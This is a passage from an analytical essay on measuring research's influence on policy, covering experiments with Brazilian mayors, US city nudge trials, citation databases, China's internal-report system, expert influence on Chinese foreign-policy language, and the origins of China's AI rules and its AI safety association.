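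The officials bid 45 tickets on average, and 99 per cent bid something. Hjort and colleagues estimated that 45 tickets were worth about $36, based on how much some officials would give up in shop gift cards. The officials had just received the tickets for free, so their bids are better evidence of curiosity than of what a municipality would pay from its budget.

Most of the random prices were zero, which meant that nearly everyone saw a result whether or not they were keen. The officials then guessed again. On average:

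new belief ≈ 0.68 × old belief + 0.32 × the study's result

An official who had expected an effect of 0.4 (in standard deviations of test scores) and read that it was 0.1 would, on average, end up at about 0.3. But about 28 per cent did not change their estimate, and 15 per cent moved away from the result, although part of this is an artefact of letting people answer only in steps of 0.1.

Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the increase was much smaller than Bayes' rule implies. The Colombian trial had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If sample size were all that mattered, the weight officials put on the study relative to their old belief should have been 10.9 times as high for the Colombian trial, but it was 1.8 times as high.

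The Brazilian mayors gave trials from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones, which surprised the researchers. American officials may differ. Nakajima (2021) found that staff at state and local education agencies preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research.

### Optimism and certainty

Officials can also conclude more from research than it supports. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school meals programme or a cash payment scheme on school enrolment, then did so again after seeing new results.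 These probabilities showed how sure people were as well as what they expected.

The policymakers expected bigger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, though they reported knowing less about the programmes. People in all three groups tended to change their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, treating imprecise and precise results too much alike. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical respondent who saw six new studies would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a perfect Bayesian, and would have a credible interval about a third too narrow.

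Neither bias is firmly established. The neglect of confidence intervals was statistically significant in only one of the three main tests, and the Brazilian officials showed no tendency to favour good news. The respondents did not ignore uncertainty altogether. When 308 of them divided real money between the programmes and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out, those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers. Respondents also responded better to precision when they saw a sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, so showing the sample size is an easy way to improve a brief.

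### Cities that ran their own trials

Governments that commission a trial, help to design it and receive the results should be the easiest to influence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The team specialises in "nudges", small changes to the wording or design of a message meant to change behaviour. One trial tested a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. City staff had cleared the legal and political obstacles before each trial began.

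On average, the nudges raised the outcome the city cared about by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15 per cent. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department involved to ask what it had sent out since its trial. Within a year they had an answer for all 73 trials, so their figures include the failures that a think tank's list of successes would leave out.

The cities had adopted a tested nudge after 20 of the trials (27 per cent), close to the 32 per cent that a panel of 118 researchers, nudge specialists and others had predicted. The panel was much worse at predicting which trials would lead to adoption.

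| Comparison | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Result zero or negative / positive and statistically significant | 25% | 30% |
| Effect in the smallest third / the largest third | 17% | 38% |
| Smaller city / larger city | 22% | 32% |
| City's original staff had left / at least one remained | 19% | 33% |
| Message new for the trial / city already sent it | 12% | 67% |

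Only the last difference is statistically significant. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed a letter or email they already sent, and kept the message in 6 of the 52 trials where it was new. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the panel had expected 11.

Cities were not randomly assigned to have existing letters, so something else could explain the gap. Sending costs and differences between cities explain it poorly. The gap is just as wide for emails and other digital messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remains when departments of the same city are compared. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia. A department that posts a tax notice every year already has the staff, the mailing list and a set date, so somebody only has to change the text. There is no such routine after a trial of a new message, and in these cases the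 cities that did not adopt the nudge sent nothing.

Evidence seems to matter more once a routine exists. Among the 21 trials with an existing message, cities adopted a nudge in 9 of the 10 with a statistically significant benefit and 5 of the 11 without one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that officials could use the findings when they had an existing message to apply them to. When asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, city officials similarly ranked priority from their leaders first and stronger evidence among the least helpful.

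A city's adoption of a nudge does not show that the trial's findings influenced it. Cities adopted a nudge after a quarter of the trials that found no benefit (top row of the table), presumably because staff liked the new wording anyway. Some of the adoptions that followed good results must have happened for the same reason. The 27 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often the findings changed what a city did, and such an estimate would require a comparison group of cities that never saw their results. The figure also leaves out less direct effects. After some trials, staff said they had used similar wording elsewhere or had gone on to run trials of their own.

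### Counting citations

Taxpayer reminders don't cite their sources, so if a Brazilian town copied its letter from the mayors' brief, a search for citations of the underlying studies would miss it. Such searches are the most common way to measure policy influence on a large scale.

The best-known tool is Overton, a commercial database. It collects documents from the public websites of governments, international organisations and think tanks, and matches the references in them to academic papers. A university can look up its researchers and see which documents cite them. Overton defines policy documents broadly, so a think tank's report counts even if no official ever opened it.

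In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang used Overton to study documents from American congressional committees and think tanks since the mid-1990s. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones, and the two sides cited few of the same papers.

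An experiment with a few hundred officials could not have revealed that pattern, which is useful evidence of how differently the two parties argue in public. It does not show that research changed more Democratic decisions, because some of the citations will be symbolic use, and the database records those the same way it would record a citation to a paper that had changed a member's mind.

Citation counts can also miss advice given in private. They would have missed Ferguson's weekend slides for Vallance but picked up the later references to Report 9. This also skews comparisons between institutions, because an agency that publishes long reports with footnotes will seem more receptive to research than one that works through confidential memos, regardless of what their officials read.

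Citations are still helpful for tracing a particular idea, because they put a date on when an institution knew of a paper.

### From town halls to national security

The experiments give much better evidence of cause and effect than citations do, but only for a narrow class of decisions. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial, and because good trials had already shown that they worked. A mayor could try them for a year and stop. Decisions about export controls or the release of a dangerous AI system lack these advantages. They may be hard to reverse, other countries will react to them, and nobody has run a trial. Officials may also hold secret intelligence that they trust more than any university research.

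The method requires many governments. A standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so an experiment with 18 governments instead of 1,818 would have had a standard error of about 53 percentage points instead of 5.3, too large to distinguish a highly effective intervention from a useless one. Randomising among officials within one government would not solve this, because officials talk to each other, as the Brazilian mayors and their tax staff evidently did. Those who received a memo would pass its contents to those who had not, and they would all be contributing to the same decision anyway.

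So there is no reason to expect the 10-point figure to hold for a national security council. It could be too high, because the stakes and the opposition are greater. It could also be too low for a new subject like AI, because people in Vivalt and Coville's survey who knew less about a programme typically moved further towards the new evidence.

The finding about routines is more likely to carry over to large governments, because they have at least as many established procedures as cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of development projects funded by the American aid agency, in which innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach many people as those that had to build one, though lower costs may explain part of the difference. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more effect in municipalities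 that already sent letters, but another model fitted the data about as well.

A crisis can overcome inertia because it brings the attention from leaders that the city officials said they lacked. Britain, for example, built much of its pandemic response in a few weeks. In ordinary times, though, governments are probably more likely to adopt a proposal that changes a number in an existing regulation than one that requires a new agency, even if the research behind the new agency is stronger.

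## Internal reports to China's leaders

China's Communist Party has a standing procedure for bringing research to its leaders, and almost all of it is secret. A scholar who wants a policy changed can write a *neican*, a restricted internal report. If a leader writes a comment or instruction on it, called a *pishi*, the scholar may receive a bonus and the party office that forwarded the report may rise in a national ranking. Officials inside the system therefore have a written record of how a leader reacted to a particular piece of research, which outside observers of closed decisions rarely see.

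In *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (2022), Taotao Zhao of Shenzhen University worked out much of the procedure by interviewing 18 people who take part in it: six officials who compile these reports in two city party offices and one provincial one, nine scholars, and three university administrators. Zhao found them through personal contacts, who then recommended others, a method known as snowball sampling. It may be the only practical way to study a classified system, but people tend to recommend people like themselves, so scholars who gave up on *neican* or refused to write them are probably under-represented. The sample includes none of the national leaders who write the most valuable *pishi*. Zhao checked the interviews against public documents and statistics, and the study is more reliable on how reports move through the system than on how often they change anything.

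### From the scholar to the leader

A *neican* is usually no longer than about 6,000 words. It describes a problem, proposes a solution and names the officials who should act. The author does not have to review the literature or present supporting evidence.

A scholar typically sends an internal report to a party general office, the staff that handles a party committee's documents and information. Some universities collect reports on the office's behalf, and Xinhua, the state news agency, runs its own channel. In Shenzhen, anyone may submit a report, and editors at the city's general office score each one somewhat as an academic journal would, but against classified standards.

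The local office can print the report in its internal journal for city or provincial leaders, and can also send it to higher offices. Provincial offices, Xinhua and certain institutions known as "direct report points" send material every day to the Central General Office in Beijing, which serves the party's top leadership. Staff there select and edit reports, compile them into classified journals and circulate these to the leaders responsible for each subject. A leader may therefore read an official's condensed version of the scholar's argument, possibly alongside another person's argument.

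One official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports reach the Central General Office each year and that Xi Jinping writes comments on only a few hundred. A leader's written comment, or *pishi*, goes to the ministries or local governments concerned, which are supposed to act on it quickly. Ministry staff may visit the region to investigate. The party offices issue certificates for reports they accept, but the wording of a *pishi* is classified, reportedly because several scholars had posted online the *pishi* their reports received.

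### Opening the system to academics

The present system dates from January 1985. Until then, local governments had mainly written to Beijing to ask permission, report emergencies and review their year's work. Market reforms were changing the economy faster than such letters could describe it, so Wang Zhaoguo, who headed the Central General Office, set up a network to supply information regularly.

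Some of the best-known successes come from those early years. In *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, Wang Shaoguang recounts how four scientists wrote to the party leadership on 3 March 1986 to urge a national effort in advanced technology. Deng Xiaoping, then China's dominant leader, wrote a *pishi* calling for an immediate decision. More than 200 experts spent the next six months drawing up a plan, which became the 863 Program. In 1987 the economist Wang Jian proposed in a *neican* sent through Xinhua that the coastal regions import materials and export finished goods on a large scale. Deng called for faster opening of the coast in January 1988, and the Politburo approved a coastal strategy on 6 February.

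The dates are consistent with the reports having influenced policy, and the 863 *pishi* was a response to a specific proposal. But Wang Shaoguang selected cases in which reports had mattered, and he co-wrote the report in one of them. The four scientists and Wang Jian were also hardly outsiders. The scientists had worked on China's nuclear weapons or satellites, and Wang Jian worked for the state planning commission.

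Ordinary academics began writing internal reports in the early 2010s. According to Zhao, leaders had become dissatisfied with their own sources, because local governments suppressed bad news and ministries' research institutes favoured their ministries. Many scholars had never heard of the system. One told Zhao that in 2013 a ministry asked her to turn a book into a 3,000-word report, and she told the officials to do it themselves because she was busy. Politburo members have since written *pishi* (comments or instructions) on several of her reports.

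At a meeting in 2013, the party also called for "new type" think tanks, and in January 2015 the party and government issued joint instructions for building them. Agencies were to announce regularly what research they needed, hold hearings and seminars, and take think tanks' findings seriously. The party chose 25 national high-end think tanks, which report directly to the Central General Office. The number had grown to 29 by the time MERICS, a German institute that studies China, published its analysis *Whispering advice, roaring praises*.

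Universities submitted 8,878 reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, according to *Does academic opinion matter?*, a later article by Zhao and Ke Xiao in Melbourne Asia Review. Party and government bodies accepted about half in both years. This high rate is weak evidence of influence, because a report can count as accepted even if only a city office took it.

### The Yinchuan points scheme

Much of this growth came from competition between local party offices. The Central General Office ranks them by the reports they contribute, and a low ranking can damage a local leader's career. The offices therefore press their own departments for reports, including some with no obvious need for policy research, such as the bureau for retired officials.

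Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region in north-western China, put numbers on all this in a 2012 document that Zhao describes.

| What a department achieves | Points |
|---|---|
| Submits its monthly quota of 20 reports | 20 |
| The city party's information office accepts a report | 5 |
| The Central General Office accepts a report | 25 |
| A leader of the Ningxia region writes a *pishi* | 20 |
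| A central leader writes a *pishi* | 30 |

If points add up across stages, a report that passes through the city office and the Central General Office and then receives a *pishi* from a central leader earns 5 + 25 + 30 = 60 points. A department can earn the same 60 by meeting its quota for three months, even if none of its reports are accepted. Meeting the quota for a year earns 240 points, as much as eight *pishi* from central leaders. For most departments, writing more reports must have been safer than trying to write a very good one.

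The scheme also gives little extra credit for attention from central leaders. A central *pishi* earns only five points more than acceptance by the Central General Office, although the office accepts far more reports than central leaders write on. None of the points in the table depend on what happened afterwards. Officials in Yinchuan could have asked a regional department whether it had acted on a *pishi*, which a foreign researcher could not easily do. Instead, they counted submissions, acceptances and comments, much as Western think tanks count downloads, media mentions and citations. Counting is easy and gives every department a score by the end of the month.

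### What a pishi can show

A *pishi* is still much better evidence of influence than a download, because it shows that someone with power saw the report, or an edited version of it, and thought it worth a response. In some cases, what the leader wrote also explains what happened next. A scholar told Zhao about two *pishi* on the scholar's own reports. In one, the leader asked for the report to go to a named official and instructed a particular department to deal with the problem, and ministries quickly investigated. In the other, the leader asked only that "the relevant departments" study the report, and it had little effect.

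In process tracing, the vague comment is "straw in the wind" evidence, which is weak. The specific instruction is closer to "smoking gun" evidence that the report caused the investigation, but it doesn't show whether the investigation changed a policy. Institutes that advertise how many *pishi* they have received count both kinds of comment together.

A *pishi* also cannot show whether the leader already agreed with the report. According to Zhao, the Central General Office accepts only subjects that leaders favour and regard as practical and urgent. Before a report reaches a leader, several editors have therefore tried to judge whether he would want to read it. MERICS points out that leaders also use *pishi* to commission research, such as a study of urban transport or background for a speech. In those cases the leader was already interested in the subject, and the research can only have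 affected what he did about it.

A *pishi* can also help local governments by giving them permission to start a project and bringing in money from the ministries. When Li Keqiang, then premier, wrote one in 2017 about a national botanical museum in Kunming, the national planning agency set up major projects to support it. A city that already wanted a museum would have good reason to find a scholar who would recommend one. The *pishi* would then affect the city, but the research might have been little more than a way to deliver the request.

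Rewards encourage researchers to seek *pishi*, written comments from leaders. Some research institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan, about an average academic's annual salary in 2018, for a *pishi* from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Some universities treat one as equal to an article in a top-quartile international journal. City officials also look for authors outside their own territory, and those in Hangzhou and Beijing approach scholars in each other's cities. In 2019 Shenzhen's universities and research institutes exceeded the quota set by the city's general office by 2,600 per cent. None of this makes the reports bad, but a rising number of *pishi* could come from more useful research, more reports, or authors learning what leaders like to comment on.

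Secrecy makes individual claims hard to check. An official told Zhao that in 2018 Xi wrote a *pishi* on a report by a private think tank in Shenzhen. The official said the report helped set the basics of the national plan for the Greater Bay Area, which links Hong Kong and Macau with nearby cities in Guangdong. That would be unusual influence for a private institute. But Zhao interviewed the official in Guangdong, where the plan is a source of prestige, and outsiders can't compare the report or the *pishi* with the plan.

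The lack of a *pishi* also proves little. A leader may read ten reports on the same problem over several years, write on none of them, and come to see the problem differently. That would be conceptual use, and the points scheme would record it as ten acceptances.

### Tracing ideas into official speeches

Sabine Mokry, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, looked for experts' influence in published texts rather than in the secret reports. Mokry argues in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (2025) that Chinese experts' influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and how clearly the leadership signals that it wants their advice.

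Mokry measured closeness by institutional ties because she could not observe friendships. She recorded whether a scholar had worked for the government, party or army, advised the Foreign Ministry, won state grants and awards, or briefed the Politburo. For think tanks, she looked at factors such as which body they answered to. Signalled demand resembles Carden's question of how much a government wants research, except that Mokry inferred it from official rules, funding and leaders' speeches. By her reading, demand for think tanks' advice rose from 2015, while demand for university scholars' advice fell after 2016, when Xi tightened ideological control of universities.

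Mokry (2023) traced ideas in *The construction of China's national interest*, the doctoral thesis behind this argument. She broke the sentences of nearly 100 official foreign policy statements into actors, verbs, qualifiers and objects to see when the official line had shifted, for example towards a "more proactive" role in making international rules. She then searched about 2,000 journal articles and 500 reports by 20 scholars and the staff of nine think tanks for earlier instances of the same shift. When she found one, she read the passage to judge whether the two were connected.

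For example, Premier Li Keqiang said in March 2019 that the world faced growing uncertainties. Mokry counted an earlier article that treated rising uncertainty as the main feature of international politics, but rejected a 2018 article because it mentioned the idea only in a footnote about an Australian government paper.

Mokry found 36 instances of influence by scholars and 85 by think-tank analysts using this method. Two-thirds of the scholars' instances came from close scholars in the period of high demand, and none came from distant scholars once demand had fallen. The think-tank results fit her theory less well. She had expected close institutes to have the most influence when demand was high, but they accounted for 22 per cent of the think-tank instances in that period and distant institutes for 35 per cent.

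These percentages are shares of the matches she found, not success rates. The distant institutes produced at most 16 per cent of the think-tank publications she searched but supplied more than half of the matches across both periods. Either they were unusually influential for their size, or they happened to write about subjects on which official language was changing.

Mokry's main example of distant experts is a pair of institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, which answer to local governments and have few formal ties to Beijing. From 2016, Chinese leaders increasingly called for reform of the rules and institutions that govern the world economy. Mokry credits the institutes' analysts with providing a rationale for reform, by identifying faults in the existing system, and with describing how China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme could help change it. She thinks they succeeded because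 the 2015 instructions had created strong demand for think tanks' advice.

This case is less secure than it looks, because in the thesis Mokry listed the reform of global economic governance among the official shifts that did not appear in the experts' writing. The book that followed, *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (Mokry, 2026), reversed that finding, possibly because it covers a larger collection of 150 statements and 4,000 publications. If adding more texts can reverse a finding, it needs support from another kind of evidence.

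Mokry's examples of close experts are two professors with strong official connections. In 2016 Wang Yiwei of Renmin University argued that China should learn from how the United States had built its influence, by offering solutions that other countries could use. Guo Shuyong of Shanghai Foreign Studies University wrote about China's growing ability to take part in global security. Starting in 2021, China launched its Global Development Initiative and Global Security Initiative, followed by a Global Civilization Initiative in 2023. Mokry concludes that the two men helped shape the idea that China should propose such initiatives, although the leadership was showing little interest in scholars' advice when they wrote.

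The gap of five years or more does not rule out influence, since conceptual use is often slow. But Wang's advice was general, and he published 105 articles between 2010 and 2019, far more than any other scholar in the thesis. Someone who writes that much about China's role in the world will anticipate some later policy by chance.

### Influence or anticipation

Chinese experts have strong reasons to write what they think leaders are about to say. State grants increasingly require scholars to use the party's own concepts, and scholars whose work displeases officials risk investigation or dismissal, both of which rose sharply from 2017. Internal reports allow franker criticism than public articles do, and Zhao found that a leader who dislikes a report is unlikely to punish its author. But that leader may never write a *pishi* for the author again, and local officials sometimes ask scholars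 to leave certain problems out. Self-censorship removes many of the ideas that leaders would reject, so the remaining ideas will resemble official policy even if nobody in government reads them.

Experts don't need special insight to anticipate the leadership, because agencies have been under instructions since 2015 to tell think tanks what the agencies want to know. If the government funds research on a subject because leaders plan to say more about it, the articles may well appear before the speeches, even though both would result from the same decision.

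Mokry's two conditions do not settle whether experts influence policy or anticipate it. High demand gives experts a better chance of being heard, but they also learn from it what to write. Closeness gives a scholar access to officials, which is also the best way to find out what they are planning. Both explanations therefore predict more matches when experts are close and demand is high. Mokry describes scholars broadening their focus after 2015, as the government was beginning to look beyond the Belt and Road, which fits anticipation at least as well as influence.

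A match in wording is therefore weaker evidence of influence when anticipation, or a phrase already common among specialists, could easily explain it. Mokry accepts that matching text does not prove influence, and her close reading removes some coincidences, but several of the remaining matches are loose. For example, she counts a 2014 article on security in Pakistan as a contribution to China's later views on regional integration, on the grounds that integration requires an end to such conflicts. Her date ranges also create a bias. She searched experts' writing from 2010 but official language only from about the time Xi took power in 2012–13, so an idea that officials had already voiced in 2011 could look like an expert's invention. Her method could also miss real influence, because a scholar may send an idea to leaders in a *neican* long before publishing it, in which case the official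 statement would appear first.

Unusual wording is stronger evidence of a researcher's influence. China calls itself a "Near-Arctic State", although it is about 1,500 kilometres from the Arctic at its closest point. Mokry cites research that traces the term to Zhang Xia of the Polar Research Institute of China, who used it in the early 2000s. Academics and then officials took it up, and it appeared in a government policy paper in 2018. Two people are unlikely to have invented such an odd phrase separately, so Zhang very probably influenced how China describes itself. It is much less certain that he influenced what China wants in the Arctic, because a government that had already decided to claim a role there would have needed a phrase like this.

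Mokry set out to measure only influence on language. She acknowledges that Chinese foreign policy can differ from Chinese rhetoric, as in the South China Sea, where the government speaks of negotiation and mutual respect while building fortified islands. Even in official rhetoric, she could trace only about a quarter of the main shifts on global governance and regional policy to the experts she studied, and some ideas appeared in official statements before the experts wrote about them.

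Anticipation explains matches least well when they come from distant experts at times of low demand, because these experts had neither inside knowledge nor much encouragement. Mokry found no such cases among the scholars. Among the think tanks, they made up about 16 instances, or 19 per cent, and she describes the influence in some of them as minor.

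## China's AI rules and its AI safety network

A regulation is more revealing than a leader's speech, whose wording can change without anyone having to act on it. Companies must obey a regulation, and officials have to settle every definition and duty in the text. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, uses this detail to work out who shaped China's AI rules.

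Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He splits a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back through ministries' documents, state newspapers, scholarly work, company reports and foreign debates. He follows an idea to any source he can find, including a magazine or a company, whereas Mokry searched only the work of selected experts. Sheehan has also talked to people who advised the drafters.

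Because he starts from finished rules, he mostly sees ideas that succeeded. Like IDRC's case studies, his method can show how an idea reached a rule, but not how often experts' ideas are adopted.

### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events such as a scandal or a popular new app create the need for a rule. Communist Party ideology, including Xi Jinping's own views, then affects how officials understand the problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue about what to do. Finally, party and government bodies write the text. Real proposals move back and forth between these layers, and Sheehan offers the funnel only as a rough guide. In his account, Xi sets the general direction, while mid-level officials and outside experts do most of the work on AI rules.

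The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the main author of those rules. It has long experience of censorship but few specialists in AI or AI law, so it consults many experts, sometimes more than 100 on a single regulation, and asks some of them to draft parts of the text. The CAC circulates the text to its bureaus and then to other ministries. It then publishes a draft for comment, consults the ministries again and issues the final version.

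Outsiders see only the published draft and the final text, but comparing them can suggest who influenced the changes. In 2021 the CAC drafted rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or shopping app. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, and China's antitrust agency had become a co-signatory. Sheehan infers that the agency asked for the ban, which is a safe inference because the CAC had little reason of its own to add it.

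### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries signed rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must digitally watermark the content and visibly label it if it might mislead the public. They must also review users' requests and the system's output. The term "deep synthesis" was unfamiliar to foreigners, and few people in China used it either.

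In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan could trace the term back only to 2020, so he searched for an older word, "deepfake", which came from the username of a Reddit user who put actresses' faces into pornographic films in 2017. Chinese state media first mentioned deepfakes in August 2018, in an article about an American military research project to detect fake videos.

Face-swapping became a popular subject in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and within two days he had deleted it and apologised. Almost all the early coverage in state media cited American research, and one Beijing newspaper cited a video by Carnegie, Sheehan's employer. In April a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness with information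 technology, and said that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

Also in early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, which brought together technology companies, universities and think tanks. Sheehan learned what the committee did from a slide deck the alliance had posted on its website. Among other things, the committee asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes.

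In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The press criticised it, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulation. In November the CAC issued rules that banned using deep learning for fake news and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks the CAC wrote them in a hurry in response to Zao, which would explain why they were vague about which applications they covered.

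Tencent, which owns the WeChat app, streaming services and a large games business, had good reason to worry about regulation. In May 2020 its research institute published a report on AI-generated content. The institute called the term "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, acknowledged the risks of fraud and disinformation, and urged governments not to rush into regulation. State media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before the report.

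In December 2020, the party's Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" when it listed them among the problems for lawmakers to address by 2025. In January 2022, the CAC published its draft regulation under the title "deep synthesis", and the word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article.

| Part of the 2022 rules | Earlier appearance | What the trail supports |
|---|---|---|
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent's report, May 2020 | The term very probably came from Tencent, by an unknown route |
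| Coverage of text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | The same report, which went far beyond face-swaps | Tencent may have widened the scope, or regulators may have planned it |
| Labels and a ban on fake news | The CAC's rules of November 2019 | The CAC developed its own earlier rules |
| A reminder to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | The likeness amendment of April 2019 | Lawmakers had already acted on the same worry |
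| An entry in the CAC's register of algorithms | The recommendation rules of 2021 | The CAC reused a tool it had just built |

Like "Near-Arctic State", the term was unusual enough to make coincidence unlikely. The vocabulary changed sometime in the 13 months between the Central Committee's document and the CAC's draft, but the dates don't show how. In 2023 Sheehan wrote that Tencent had "managed to introduce and popularize" the term. But a year later, after studying the case in detail, he called its route into the drafting process a mystery. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or it may have spread among specialists until officials picked it up.

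Tencent gained less from this than the new title suggests. It had asked for tolerance, but the CAC imposed watermarks, reviews and security assessments. Tencent's report listed so many uses for the technology that it may have shown officials how much more there was to regulate, and so made the rules broader. Anyone who measured the company's influence by searching for its phrase would miss this and count the report as a clear success.

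Sheehan has better evidence about the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which requires companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. This is an unusual concern for the CAC, which censors the internet. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long article about food-delivery riders who ran red lights because the apps gave them too little time. The journalists drew on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders. The article caused a public outcry, and the CAC's draft followed 11 months later. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the provision.

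This testimony comes close to proving that the research influenced officials, and the Tencent case has no comparable evidence. By this account, the sociologists' influence was indirect, because officials responded to an angry public that had read the journalists' version of the research. The riders had also been striking more often, and police detained some of the strike leaders, so the government was worried about unrest as well as algorithms.

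The origin of the algorithm register is harder to establish. Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, called for one in 2016, and an expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. But China already kept registers of websites, books and construction projects, so the CAC could easily have thought of this one on its own.

### The scientists who feared losing control

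Deepfakes and delivery apps had already angered the public by the time officials wrote these rules. But few Chinese people were demanding protection from an AI system that might escape human control or help terrorists make a biological weapon. If experts persuaded the leadership to take these dangers seriously, they had much less public pressure behind them.

This is hard to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of AI systems escaping human control, hackers or forbidden political content.

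Some prominent scientists were worried about losing control of AI. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan describes a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the head of a large AI laboratory. The paper argued that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass humans, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had unusual access to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders. The Politburo regularly holds study sessions at which an expert lectures, and Gao led its first session on AI. But that was in 2018, three years before the paper, so the lecture is not evidence that he gave the leaders this warning.

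Three people at Tsinghua University in Beijing became central to the campaign for a Chinese safety institute. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, after a career in the United States. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about advanced AI. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar, advises China's cabinet, the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

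Xue also chaired an expert committee at the science ministry. In September 2021 the committee published a set of ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control". Two years later Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same phrase. The timing is consistent with influence, and Xue's committee had official standing. But people around the world use these words when writing about AI, so the match is much weaker evidence of influence than the one for "deep synthesis". Party leaders had also been saying for years that AI must be "controllable", though Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control its own technology.

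### How CnAISDA came about

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of advanced AI and invited China, despite objections. A Chinese vice minister attended, and China signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm. At the summit Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models and study their risks.

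Several Chinese experts now wanted an AI safety institute too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what followed. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about the idea. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes, and websites appeared, supposedly representing China's official one. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national "research network".

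The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name calls it a "network", which is more accurate because it links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research institutes under the industry ministry. This structure meant the government did not have to choose between the rivals.

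CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its members test AI models, but the association doesn't, and at its launch it had no apparent staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name varied with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

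Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media articles and party documents. It is convincing about who campaigned for the association but much less informative about why the government agreed. They could not establish which government department had backed it. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up in the online magazine AI Frontiers, the same three authors report that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, later publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government support.

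### Xi's speech and the seat abroad

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues are rightly cautious, writing that a recent speech by Xi suggests the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

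The timing is consistent with influence from CnAISDA, which had launched two months earlier with a document calling for "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic AI systems. But officials could have written the summary without hearing from CnAISDA, because the party normally uses this vocabulary for emergencies. The Third Plenum had already used similar language about monitoring and early warning for biological hazards.

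The influence may also have come from Zheng Nanning, who gave the April lecture and is not among the CnAISDA leaders named in the follow-up article. Three months later he warned publicly that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to the *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety research group. If he said the same to the Politburo, a scientist did put the argument directly to China's leaders. That would support the claim that safety experts have influence, but it would not show that the new association gave them any.

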